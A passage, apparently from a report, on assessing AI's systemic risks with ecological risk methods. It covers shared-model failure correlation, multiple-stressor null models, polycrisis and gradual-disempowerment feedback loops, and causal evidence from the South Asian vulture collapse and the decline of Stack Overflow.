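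Whether five such events in a week are surprising depends on how often they normally happen. If large organisations have 20 outages of this size a year, at independent times, about 0.3% of years will include a calendar week with five or more. If they have 50, 15% of years will. Nobody keeps an agreed count, and the answer also depends on which outages journalists choose to include after the first few have caught their attention.

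A cluster of failures therefore justifies looking for a common cause but does not prove there is one, and a lack of evidence for a link does not prove the failures were independent. The same report described an indirect route, in which organisations hurry to repair security flaws that AI has found and the repairs cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. Investigators could test this explanation for the other outages by checking whether each followed a similar repair. If the explanation held, AI would be a common cause of the failures even if none of the organisations depended on an AI model.

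### Mapping, joint testing and stress scenarios

Because past averages are uninformative, an assessor has to examine the connections directly. She can start with a map of dependencies, which requires no test data. A map for ten hospitals in a region might look like this.

| Layer | How the ten hospitals divide | Most hospitals affected by one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Product they bought | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
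| Model inside the product | 6, 4 | 6 |
| Data centre that runs it | 8, 2 | 8 |

A failure at one data centre could leave eight hospitals without their AI system, even though a list of purchases would suggest five independent suppliers. Ghanem lists what else two systems may have in common, including their training data, the original model they were built from, the way developers adjusted it, and the tools around it. Using a different supplier changes the adjustment procedure and sometimes the original model, but rarely the data, because most developers train on overlapping public text. The map should also record how much work each system does and how long staff can manage without it. Hospitals that share a model for drafting letters are much less exposed than hospitals that share one for sorting emergency patients.

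Where the map shows a shared component, the assessor should next give all the models the same cases and record which cases each gets wrong. Separate accuracy scores don't show whether the models fail on the same cases. Nogueira and colleagues check for this by comparing the overlap in failures with the overlap expected by chance. If two systems fail *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> of *T* cases, independent failures should overlap on about *F*<sub>1</sub> × *F*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *T* of them. Two systems that each fail 50 cases in 1,000 should therefore share 2 or 3 failures. If they share 20, the assessor has found a common weakness and can read the 20 cases to see what it is.

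Very accurate systems rarely fail together, so a small test can't measure how often they do. If two systems each miss 2% of cases and their errors are independent, both would be expected to miss only 0.4 cases in 1,000. The assessor therefore needs many cases, or a set chosen for its difficulty and for groups that may be missing from the training data. She should test unaided clinicians on the same set to find out how much of the overlap comes from hard cases. Letting another model mark the answers is risky, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models by accepting wrong answers that match its own. The test also has to be repeatable, because its result is out of date once a developer updates a model.

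Stress scenarios connect these findings to the endpoint, such as the largest number of emergency departments out of service at once. Suppose the ten hospitals are each 80% full. Their patients would fill eight hospitals, so the region can treat everyone with two departments out of service, but not with three. If each department is out on 1% of days, independently of the others, three or more will be out together about once in 24 years. If a tenth of each department's failures instead strike all ten at once, this will happen about once in two and a half years, even though each department is still out on 1% of days.

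The scenarios should include errors as well as outages. In an outage exercise, the hospitals switch the system off for a night and measure how many patients they can treat and how long patients wait. In an error exercise, the organisers insert wrong advice into a training copy of the system and count how many cases pass before anyone objects. The assessor can also ask what would happen if the supplier withdrew the model permanently. These exercises test people as well as software, and they can reveal dependencies that nobody had mapped, such as a telephone system that runs in the same data centre as the AI system. They cannot show how often a scenario will occur, so assessors must still use judgement to estimate the frequency of events without precedent.

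### When uniformity is better

Having many users share one AI model has advantages. When the supplier repairs the model, every user gets the repair, whereas ten suppliers would each have to find and repair their own model's faults. A widely used system also produces more reports of each fault. The corn blight did great damage, but it had one identifiable cause and lasted one year. The best model may also be much better than the alternatives, in which case variety gives some patients worse service. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Any one of those would have matched the best three-program votes and done better than the roughly one third of votes that still failed.

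Uniformity is the better choice when harms add up person by person. Suppose that one skin-cancer program misses 2% of cancers and that a mixture of programs would miss 4%. If each patient is examined once, the single program misses half as many cancers, however its errors are distributed among patients. The better choice can change if patients seek second opinions. With the single program, a second examination repeats the mistake, and 2% of cancers are still missed. With two programs whose errors were independent, only 0.16% would be missed. The measurements above suggest that real programs would fall somewhere between.

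Job applicants may also gain from uniformity. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that applicants can be better off on average when employers use the same model. Roughly the same number of people get jobs, but those who receive offers have more to choose from. People whom the model ranks low are worse off, so this argument supports uniformity only if average welfare is the right endpoint.

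Variety is the better choice when harm rises sharply beyond some number of failures, as it does for the ten hospitals. Suppose that a shared system fails on 0.1% of days, ten times less often than each separate system, but puts all ten departments out of service when it does. The average number of departments out of service falls by nine tenths, but the region loses three or more departments at once about every 2.7 years instead of every 24. The shared system would have to fail about 88 times less often than each separate system for the region to be as safe from overload.

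Institutions can often share the best model and also keep a backup that works differently. Ghanem notes that fixed-rule programs and mathematical proofs do not inherit a language model's blind spots. A hospital could use the same model as its neighbours to suggest treatments and run every prescription through a simple program that rejects doses above a set limit. The program would catch a dangerous dose whatever its cause, but not a safe dose of the wrong drug, so staff would still need enough practice without the model to question its suggestions.

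## Combining AI with other pressures

The ten hospitals in the stress scenario were each 80% full, so the region could lose two emergency departments and still treat everyone. It could also treat everyone in a bad flu season that filled all ten hospitals to 95%. But if it lost two departments during that flu season, there would be enough patients to fill nine and a half hospitals and only eight to take them, so about one patient in six would go without treatment.

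AI is spreading through societies that already face other pressures, so assessors will often have to consider the combined effects of AI and those pressures. Local newspapers, for example, were closing long before chatbots appeared. Ecologists have the same problem with a river that receives pesticides, sewage and warm water at once. They compare the observed joint effect with the prediction of a null model, which assumes that the stressors do not interact. A joint effect stronger than predicted is called synergism, and a weaker one is called antagonism. Several null models exist, and their predictions often differ.

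### Three null models

Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, discuss three that ecologists commonly use. In the formulas, *C* is the response without any stressor (the control), and *A* and *B* are the responses to each stressor alone. The last column applies the formulas to a lake with 100 species when undisturbed, 60 after warming alone and 50 after a pesticide alone.

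| Null model | Predicted response to both stressors | Species left in the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | *A* + *B* − *C* | 10 |
| Multiplicative | *A* × *B* ÷ *C* | 30 |
| Dominance | the worse of *A* and *B* | 50 |

Suppose 25 species remain when the lake is exposed to both warming and the pesticide. An ecologist using the additive model will report antagonism, because more species survived than the predicted 10. A colleague using the multiplicative or dominance model will report synergism from the same count.

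The choice among the additive, multiplicative and dominance models should depend on whether the same species are sensitive to both stressors. In a community of 100 species, warming alone removes 40 and the pesticide alone removes 50. If no species is sensitive to both, the two together leave 10, as in the additive model. If sensitivity to one is unrelated to sensitivity to the other, the pesticide removes half of the 60 species that survive warming and leaves 30, as in the multiplicative model. If the pesticide removes all 40 species that warming removes, 50 remain, as in the dominance model.

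A count of 25 would mean that 15 species were sensitive to both stressors, compared with the 20 expected by chance. Overlap between the sensitive groups can explain any count from 10 to 50, but a count outside that range needs another explanation. For example, warm water speeds up animals' metabolism, which may increase the amount of pesticide they take in.

The additive model can also predict a negative number of species. If warming had left 40 species, the model would predict −10 under both stressors. An ecologist would then find antagonism simply because the actual count cannot fall below zero.

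The multiplicative and dominance models must be applied to survivors, not deaths. Suppose 10 of 100 fish die without any stressor, 46 of 100 die under one stressor and 55 of 100 die under another. The survivors number 90, 54 and 45, so the multiplicative model predicts 54 × 45 ÷ 90 = 27 survivors under both stressors. The same formula applied to deaths gives 46 × 55 ÷ 10 = 253 deaths, which is impossible with 100 fish. The additive model predicts 9 survivors whether it is applied to survivors or deaths.

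The argument about overlapping sensitivities also applies only to yes-or-no responses, such as survival. A fish can lose a little weight or a lot, and the total weight of fish in a tank does not show which fish lost it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore limit this way of choosing a null model to counts and proportions.

### Mixtures of chemicals

Toxicologists choose a null model according to how the chemicals work. If two chemicals act in the same way, they treat one as a weaker or stronger form of the other, an approach called concentration addition. Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, write it as

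joint effect = *f*(*a* + γ*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two concentrations, γ is the strength of the second chemical relative to the first, and *f* gives the effect of any concentration of the first chemical.

Suppose one chemical kills half the fish at 10 micrograms per litre, and another that acts in the same way kills half at 20. The second is half as strong, so γ is 0.5. Water with 5 micrograms per litre of the first and 10 of the second is equivalent to water with 10 of the first, so half the fish die. At those concentrations, either chemical alone might kill only 6%.

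If the chemicals act in different ways, toxicologists use independent action, which is the multiplicative model written in terms of deaths. If one chemical alone kills a share *p* of the fish and the other alone kills a share *q*, together they kill *p* + *q* − *pq*. Two chemicals that each kill 6% alone would then kill about 12% together, a quarter of the deaths that concentration addition predicts.

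Another rule, stressor addition, assumes that each animal has one fixed capacity for all kinds of stress. Two moderate stresses can then overwhelm an animal that would survive either one alone. In an example from Dey and Koops, one stressor alone kills 30% of a population and the other 11%. Together they kill 30% under the dominance model and 78% under stressor addition. The hospitals in the flu season are a simple case of the same idea, because every emergency in the region uses the same stock of spare beds.

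### What reviews of experiments found

Crain, Kroeker and Halpern reviewed 170 studies of paired stressors in *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (2008). The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects (antagonistic) in 38% of cases, larger (synergistic) in 36% and equal to the sum (additive) in 26%. This suggests that adding the separate effects of two stressors usually does not predict their joint effect.

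Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, found problems with these categories for pairs of stressors that push in opposite directions. For instance, nutrients speed up the decay of dead leaves, and sediment slows it. If leaves decay faster under both than under nutrients alone, the 2008 rules give synergism or antagonism depending on whether the researcher records how much of the leaves remains or how fast they decay. When Piggott and colleagues sorted the same studies with a rule that takes account of direction, antagonism rose to 43% and synergism fell to 31%.

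A second problem concerns logarithms. Biologists often convert their data to logarithms to satisfy the assumptions of a statistical test, but adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers:

log *A* + log *B* − log *C* = log(*A* × *B* ÷ *C*)

A researcher who tests for additivity on log-transformed data is therefore testing the multiplicative model. In the lake, that researcher would compare the 25 surviving species with the multiplicative prediction of 30 and report synergism, although the additive model predicts 10. According to Pimentel and colleagues, Griffen and colleagues found that about a third of the studies in the 2008 review had log-transformed their data and then discussed the results as if they had tested the additive model. Crain's team recalculated the interactions on a common scale, so the mistake probably affects the conclusions of the individual studies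 more than the review's percentages.

Dey and Koops simulated 250,000 combinations of two stressors to test how much the choice of null model matters. The highest and lowest death rates that five null models predicted typically differed by 44 percentage points. No model always predicted the highest death rate, so a regulator cannot be cautious simply by picking one.

Dey and Koops then reanalysed 121 survival experiments from the 2008 review and a similar one. The observed death rate fell within the range of the five models' predictions in 54% of the experiments. It was higher than all five models predicted in 24%, and lower than all five predicted in 22%. The additive model by itself came within five percentage points of the observed rate in only 29%. On average, four of the five models underestimated the death rate by 7 to 13 percentage points, and the stressor addition model overestimated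 it by about 6. Dey and Koops recommend using the whole range of reasonable predictions, even though it is often wide. In their simulations, the strength of each stressor affected the result more than the choice of null model did, so studies of single stressors remain essential.

A more recent synthesis is less alarming. *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions* (Schäfer, Baikova and colleagues, 2025) combined 51 freshwater datasets and compared the joint effects of pairs of stressors with the predictions of the multiplicative model. For the number of species, nearly all joint effects matched the prediction. For ecosystem functions such as leaf decay and algal growth, 14% were antagonistic (weaker than predicted) and 3% synergistic (stronger). The weaker effects may be due to surviving species taking over some of the work of the lost ones.

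Earlier reviews commonly reported deviations in 50% to 80% of cases. Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of the difference from their own result to method. The earlier reviews mostly tested whether a deviation was statistically significant, which depends heavily on sample size, and seldom reported how large it was. Schäfer and colleagues instead counted only deviations above a minimum size. The deviations they found were spread evenly enough around the prediction to suggest they arose by chance.

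But their test was lenient. They measured effects on a logarithmic scale and counted a joint effect as a match if it was between half and twice the predicted one. In the lake, any number of surviving species from 9 to 55 would count as a match, and that range includes the predictions of the additive, multiplicative and dominance models. The result is good evidence that very large departures from the prediction are uncommon in such experiments, but it does little to show that the multiplicative model is right. About 85% of the data came from small experiments that lasted less than 90 days.

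Schäfer and colleagues found one sign that the number of stressors matters in itself. The same loss of species went with a larger loss of ecosystem function when three stressors were responsible than when one was. They suggest that several stressors weaken more of the surviving species, which a count of species does not reveal. Similarly, the simulated fish populations withstood any single 10% cut in reproduction but not three at once.

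### How regulators and mapmakers add pressures up

Regulators have to assess combined risks before ecologists agree on how to do it. EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (January 2025) advise agency staff on judging the combined risk from several stressors. The guidelines focus on human health, cover only the planning stage and are not legally binding.

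EPA asks its assessors to determine early whether a cumulative assessment suits the decision at hand and whether they have the data, methods, time and money to carry one out. They can begin with a group of stressors, as EPA traditionally has, or with a vulnerable community. They can also begin with a harm people already suffer, such as heart disease, and work back to its possible causes.

The work proceeds in tiers, as in an ecological assessment, starting with Tier 0, which adds up rough, deliberately cautious estimates. The hazard quotient is the human-health counterpart of the ecologists' risk quotient, and EPA usually regards a value of 1 or less as safe for a single chemical. When it screens several chemicals together, it uses 0.1 for each, since ten chemicals at 0.1 would add up to 1. EPA typically adds the doses of chemicals that act alike, as in concentration addition, but it has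 combined the responses for chemicals that cause the same harm in different ways.

EPA's guidance is least developed for nonchemical stressors, the kind of pressure that most resembles AI. EPA acknowledges that few cumulative assessments had shown how to include such stressors, which include poverty and poor access to health care. Where no method exists, it suggests marking the stressor on the conceptual model and describing it in words when reporting the risk.

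Marine scientists combine very different pressures to map human impacts on the sea. They typically divide the water into squares, score the effects of fishing, shipping, pollution and warming on the habitats in each square, and add up the scores. *A meta-analysis of multiple stressors on seagrasses* (Stockbridge, Jones and Gillanders, 2020) cites a review of 40 such assessments, 35 of which assumed that effects are additive.

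They checked this assumption against experiments on seagrass, which grows in shallow water near crowded coasts. Of 201 combinations of stressors, 115 were additive, 73 synergistic and 13 antagonistic. The additive share may be too high, because they classed a combination as additive whenever the data could not rule out an additive effect, and 81% of the studies had fewer than five samples. However, studies with more than ten samples did not find interactions more often. Adding a third stressor could change the result. Warming and reduced light had an additive effect until researchers added nutrients, and then the seagrass did worse than the sum of the separate effects predicted.

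Assuming that the effects of separate pressures add up can mislead policy. Muddy runoff harms seagrass by blocking light, but it also shades the plants from ultraviolet radiation. A manager who relied on a map that adds the effects together would expect the full benefit from clearing the water and might get much less.

Someone could draw a similar map of pressures on public knowledge, scoring each county for newspaper closures, social media use and AI use. It would be a reasonable Tier 0 screen because it would show where the pressures overlap. The total scores would mean little until someone had tested how the pressures combine.

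### Local news, social media and AI summaries

Such a test needs one endpoint that all the stressors could affect. Suppose an assessor chooses the share of adults in a county who know the outcome of a specific local decision, such as whether the council will close a school. The stressors are the loss of the local newspaper, a habit of getting news from social media, and AI summaries that answer a question without the reader having to open an article. In this invented example, 60% of adults know the outcome when none of the stressors is present. The figure is 45% with only the newspaper gone, 54% with only the social media habit, and 51% with only AI summaries.

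For three stressors with responses *A*, *B* and *D*, the additive model becomes *A* + *B* + *D* − 2*C*, and the multiplicative model becomes *A* × *B* × *D* ÷ *C*². The table shows each model's predictions for a county with all three stressors and for the same county without the AI summaries.

| Null model | Share who know, all three stressors | Share who know, without AI summaries | Gain from removing AI summaries |
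|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 30% | 39% | 9 points |
| Multiplicative | 34% | 41% | 6 points |
| Dominance | 45% | 45% | none |

The models differ most on how much removing AI summaries would help, which is what a policymaker would want to know. An experiment on the summaries alone would show a loss of 9 points in the share of people who know the outcome, but removing them from a county that has already lost its newspaper might restore all 9 points or none. The assessor also has to apply the multiplicative formula to the share who know the outcome. Applied to the share who do not, it would predict that only 23% know, instead of 34%.

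To choose between the models, the assessor needs to know whether the same people are vulnerable to each pressure. If the newspaper's closure mostly affects older readers who never use AI, and the summaries mostly affect younger people who never bought a paper, the additive model fits. If all three pressures reduce knowledge among the same people, perhaps those with little interest in politics, the dominance model fits better. Surveying a separate sample about each pressure would not show whether the same people are vulnerable. Researchers would have to test the same people under different conditions, or at least record the age, habits and interests of those who lose knowledge under each.

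They would also need to measure the joint effect directly. A search company could switch AI summaries on or off at random for users in counties with and without a newspaper. Newspapers do not close at random, however, so the experimenter would still have to separate the effects of the closures from those of their causes. Covering every combination of three stressors takes eight groups. Even the simplest comparison, with one group for no stressor, one for each stressor alone and one for all three, would need about 4,000 people per group to separate the additive prediction of 30% from the multiplicative prediction of 34% by two standard errors. About 350 per group would be enough to separate 30% from the dominance model's 45%. From a small survey, a policymaker could therefore learn whether removing the summaries is likely to help at all, but not exactly how much.

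AI summaries may also interact with the loss of a newspaper in ways that overlap between groups doesn't explain. If no reporter attended the council meeting, an AI system may have nothing accurate to summarise, and its answers could do more harm than in a county with a newspaper, which would be synergism. But an AI system that reads the council's published minutes could give residents information that nobody reports any more. AI summaries would then be a stressor in counties that still have a newspaper but help those that have lost one, much as nutrients feed some species and harm others. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking the content of the summaries in each kind of county before they survey anyone.

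Combining the effects of several AI products calls for a different rule. A chatbot and a search summary probably affect readers in much the same way, by giving an answer that leaves them no reason to look further. The assessor can therefore use concentration addition and add up the questions that people settle without opening a source, whichever product they used. The effect of each product studied alone might be too small to notice, as with the two chemicals that each killed 6% of the fish. The result would hold only for the amount of use studied. Dey and Koops warn that stressors whose effects add up at one intensity may combine differently at another.

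### When one harm causes another

The null models assume that the stressors stay the same while they act, but in a society one harm can increase another. In 2008, rising oil prices made fertiliser more expensive and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel instead of food. A long drought in Australia cut harvests, some governments restricted food exports, and food prices surged. Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025), in *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis*, use this episode to study a "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled. Researchers still dispute the size of many factors' contributions, but the link between energy and food prices is well established.

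Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could produce a polycrisis of its own. He predicts that AI will cause several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He argues that the result could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. An ecologist would call this interaction strong synergism relative to an additive null model.

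His main reason is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Growing inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Frequent emergencies can exhaust institutions, just as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to repair public services. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

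This is close to stressor addition, with a society's capacity to cope in place of an animal's. It can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. If Bales is right, a cyberattack of a given size should do more damage where unemployment is high and services are stretched, and the extra damage should grow as spare capacity runs out. Strong synergism was rare in the freshwater experiments, but that is only a weak reason to doubt Bales, because a tank of algae has no equivalent of shared services, such as hospitals, that can be overwhelmed.

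Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, but he accepts that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead governments to regulate AI carefully and so prevent other damage. An estimate of the overall risk would have to include such cases.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that can happen without an accident or attack. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. If AI does the work instead, people lose wages, bargaining power and some of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to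 its citizens than one that needs their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence over the economy, government and culture to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. The economy might grow quickly throughout, so most people could feel prosperous while they lost control over it. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them and, at worst, to secure the basic means of survival.

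Chin classes gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk involving many AI systems. In one way Chin says this could happen, AI becomes capable, organisations adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford basic needs. Because no single system causes the harm, Chin concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed after release, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

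How far a loop of this kind would go depends on the strength of its links. Suppose that a loss of economic influence leads to a loss of political influence *x* times as large, which leads to a cultural loss *y* times as large as the political one, which returns as a further economic loss *z* times as large as the cultural one. Over many rounds,

total economic loss = first loss ÷ (1 − *xyz*)

If every link has a strength of 0.8, the first loss roughly doubles. It grows to 3.7 times its original size at 0.9, seven times at 0.95, and without limit at 1. A modest error in measuring the links could therefore lead assessors to confuse a serious problem with a runaway one. Kulveit and colleagues give incentive-based reasons to expect strong links, but incentives alone do not determine whether a link has a strength of 0.5 or 1.

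The links may also work in the other direction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they leave out conflict and collective action, and so depict a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In the formula, a reaction that reverses part of each loss makes *xyz* negative. If it reverses half, *xyz* is −0.5 and the total settles at two thirds of the first loss.

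Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect it to fail because firms and governments that hold back will lose to those that do not, and because companies will use their new wealth to shape the politics and culture that might restrain them. The disagreement is about whether resistance is stronger than these pressures, and reasoning alone cannot settle it. Jedlička also warns that expectations can themselves cause harm. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could similarly cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

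If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments in countries where AI replaces more workers should later rely less on taxes from wages, listen less to ordinary voters and pass laws that make further replacement easier. If Jedlička is right, job losses should often provoke strikes, new regulation or changes of government that slow the process. Researchers could track the share of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, put at around 60% of US output for over a century. A fall in that share would be consistent with the start of the feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it could have other causes, and it wouldn't show whether the later steps were happening. To detect those, researchers would need a separate record of how closely laws follow the wishes of people who live on their wages, starting before the share has fallen far.

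## Finding out whether AI caused an observed change

Records like these can show a change but not its cause. A retrospective assessment works backwards from the change to its cause, even though many other things happened in the same years and nobody can rerun them.

EPA's *Stressor Identification Guidance Document* (2000) describes how to find out what damaged a river or lake. Investigators first describe the damage: which species are missing, where, and since when. Before gathering evidence, they list every plausible cause, including those that local people suspect, because people who start with one suspect tend to look only for evidence that implicates it. They then gather evidence on each candidate, from the damaged place and from elsewhere, and reach a conclusion in one of three ways. They can eliminate a candidate, for example because the fish began dying before the factory opened. They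 can diagnose the cause if it leaves a distinctive mark in the animals. Otherwise, they compare the strength of the evidence for each remaining candidate.

### The loss of South Asia's vultures

In the 1990s the vultures of South Asia began to disappear. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* reports that by 2007 the oriental white-backed vulture had fallen to 0.1% of its early-1990s numbers, and two related species together to 3.2%. There were several possible causes. Vultures elsewhere have declined because of lack of food, collisions with structures, lead from ammunition, and poison, sometimes meant for other animals. Investigators also suspected an infectious disease.

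Many of the dead vultures had visceral gout, in which uric acid crystals build up on the organs after kidney failure. In Pakistan, Lindsay Oaks and colleagues (2004) found residues of diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug, in all 25 of the birds they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes. Vets gave diclofenac to cattle, and vultures ate the cattle that died. *Effectiveness of Action in India to Reduce Exposure of Gyps Vultures* describes experiments on captive vultures of four species, in which birds dosed with the drug died within days with the same damage as the wild ones.

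The drug could kill a vulture, but it was not obvious that enough carcasses contained it to empty a subcontinent. A simple calculation shows how few would do. A vulture that feeds every three days eats about 122 meals a year. If a share *c* of carcasses is lethal, its chance of surviving a year of meals is

(1 − *c*)<sup>122</sup>

White-backed vultures in India were declining by 48% a year. If their numbers would otherwise have been stable, the expression must equal 0.52, so *c* is about 0.5%, or one carcass in 187. For a decline of 22% a year, the lowest rate that *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures* gives, about one carcass in 490 would be enough to cause the decline. In a fuller model that Rhys Green and other researchers published in 2004, the share needed was between one in 130 and one in 760.

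The real share of contaminated carcasses was higher. In *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) tested 1,848 livers from dead livestock and found diclofenac in 10% of them. They then estimated the average concentration in the whole carcass (38% of that in the liver), the dose in one meal, the chance that the dose was fatal, and the effect of those deaths on the population. An assessor predicting a new chemical's effects follows much the same steps. The estimates predicted a decline of 80% to 99% a year, compared with the observed 48%. The prediction was imprecise and the gap was not statistically significant, so the survey shows that the drug was sufficient to explain the collapse but is a poor guide to how fast it happened.

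The case illustrates nine considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. EPA's *Framework for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1992) included them for use in ecology.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence on the vultures |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the effect large? | Three species fell by more than 95% |
| Consistency | Do different places agree? | Dead birds in India, Pakistan and Nepal had the same damage |
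| Specificity | Does the cause go with a particular effect? | Residues and kidney failure occurred together |
| Timing | Did the exposure come first? | Vets used the drug from the 1990s, when the declines began |
| Gradient | Does more exposure do more harm? | Larger doses killed a larger share of birds |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | The drug destroys the kidneys, and vultures eat treated cattle |
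| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known? | The drug breaks down quickly, but vultures kept finding new carcasses |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the effect? | The decline slowed after India stopped the drug's manufacture for animals in 2006 |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Ketoprofen and nimesulide, two similar drugs, also kill these vultures |

Hill thought that none of the nine considerations could prove a cause and that none was required, although a cause cannot follow its effect. Few cases satisfy all nine as well as this one, and even here, according to *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, millions of birds died before anyone identified the cause and acted.

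### Before, after and elsewhere

Investigators often compare a damaged place with a reference site, a similar place without the suspected cause. This can mislead because the two places may always have differed, and comparing one place before and after an event can mislead because something else may have changed at the same time. A before-after-control-impact design combines the two comparisons. Suppose a stream below a new factory goes from 40 insect species to 20, while a similar stream without a factory goes from 42 to 34 in the same dry years. The first stream lost 20 species and the second lost 8, so the estimated effect of the factory is a loss of 12. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both streams would have changed by the same amount without the factory.

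Karen Kidd and colleagues (2007) used this design in the Canadian lake experiment, in which a synthetic oestrogen almost wiped out the minnows. They studied the fish for two years, then added the hormone in the summers of 2001 to 2003, and kept counting afterwards. Nearby lakes that received no hormone served as controls, so bad weather across the region could not explain the collapse. Only one lake received the hormone, so the controls could not rule out a cause specific to that lake. But the males there began to make egg-yolk protein before the population fell, as toxicologists would expect if the hormone were the cause, and the minnows recovered after the additions stopped.

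The population did not collapse until the autumn of the second year, when hardly any young fish appeared, and breeding kept failing for two years after the last dose. A study that ended after one summer would have found altered males but still plenty of fish. Similarly, a school that tried chatbots for a year might see pupils' habits change but no decline in their knowledge, and learn little about the effects on the next class.

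### Question-and-answer sites

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, was an early test of whether people who turn to chatbots contribute less in public. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. But they had already been falling for years, from about 110,000 in 2016, so the earlier trend was also a candidate cause of the drop.

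*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity on Stack Overflow with activity on four reference sites. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the early version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Activity on all five sites had followed similar trends before ChatGPT was released. Over the six months after the release, activity on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower relative to the other sites, and by the end of April 2023 it was about 25% lower.

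The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT anyway, which would have reduced activity on the reference sites as well. They also found that questions and answers fell further for more widely used programming languages, which the model had probably learned from more examples. The weak point is that only one of the five sites, Stack Overflow, counts as exposed. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, there would have been a one in five chance that Stack Overflow fell furthest. The close match in timing makes such a coincidence less likely, but the statistical tests do not rule it out because they group the evidence by month, not by site.

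Another early study, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and estimated a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. It found a sharp drop in posts by new users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a slight drop among new users and larger drops among people who had posted before. The difference matters for the future of such sites because newcomers replace the members who leave.

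The 2024 comparison can't simply be extended to the present because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, the reference sites are now exposed too. Later models became good at mathematics, and equally capable ones became available in Russia and China. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared Stack Overflow with its own past. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend. A three-year projection can be wrong, but if ChatGPT had no effect, questions would have had to fall that far below the trend without it. This design cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of anything else that happened to the site after 2022, such as a moderators' strike in 2023 or members leaving because others had left.

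The study does provide evidence on the two rival models of the knowledge pathway, which differ over whether hard questions would stay on public forums. Han and colleagues sorted a sample of 54,600 questions about the Python language by difficulty. Advanced questions rose from about 15% of the total to 54%, and basic ones fell from 33% to 7%, but the total was shrinking. If the same shares held across the site, then for every 100 questions expected on the old trend, people now ask about 20, including 11 advanced questions instead of 15 and about one basic question instead of 33. Most hard questions therefore remain, though their number has not increased, and beginners have lost most of the easy questions that once served as their way in.

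Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped Stack Overflow's users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. People who had mostly asked questions then asked fewer and answered more, and a smaller share of their answers was accepted than before. People who had mostly answered gave fewer answers. ChatGPT may explain these changes, and the first group's answers did come to resemble the chatbot's. But someone who happens to post mostly questions in one year will tend to post a more even mix in the next anyway. Because the year used to define the groups ended when ChatGPT appeared, this shift would coincide with any effect of ChatGPT. Repeating the analysis around a date a year earlier would show how much of the change comes from this tendency.

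Hill's consideration of experiment is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody has withdrawn chatbots from a society for long. Italy came closest in the spring of 2023, when Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers there with developers elsewhere. The Italian developers' knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban, and after access returned it was 9.6% higher than before the ban. This is evidence against the idea that developers simply replace public sharing with private chats, but it is weak because many Italians got around the block and four weeks is a short time in which to resume an old habit.

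### Words as a sign of AI use

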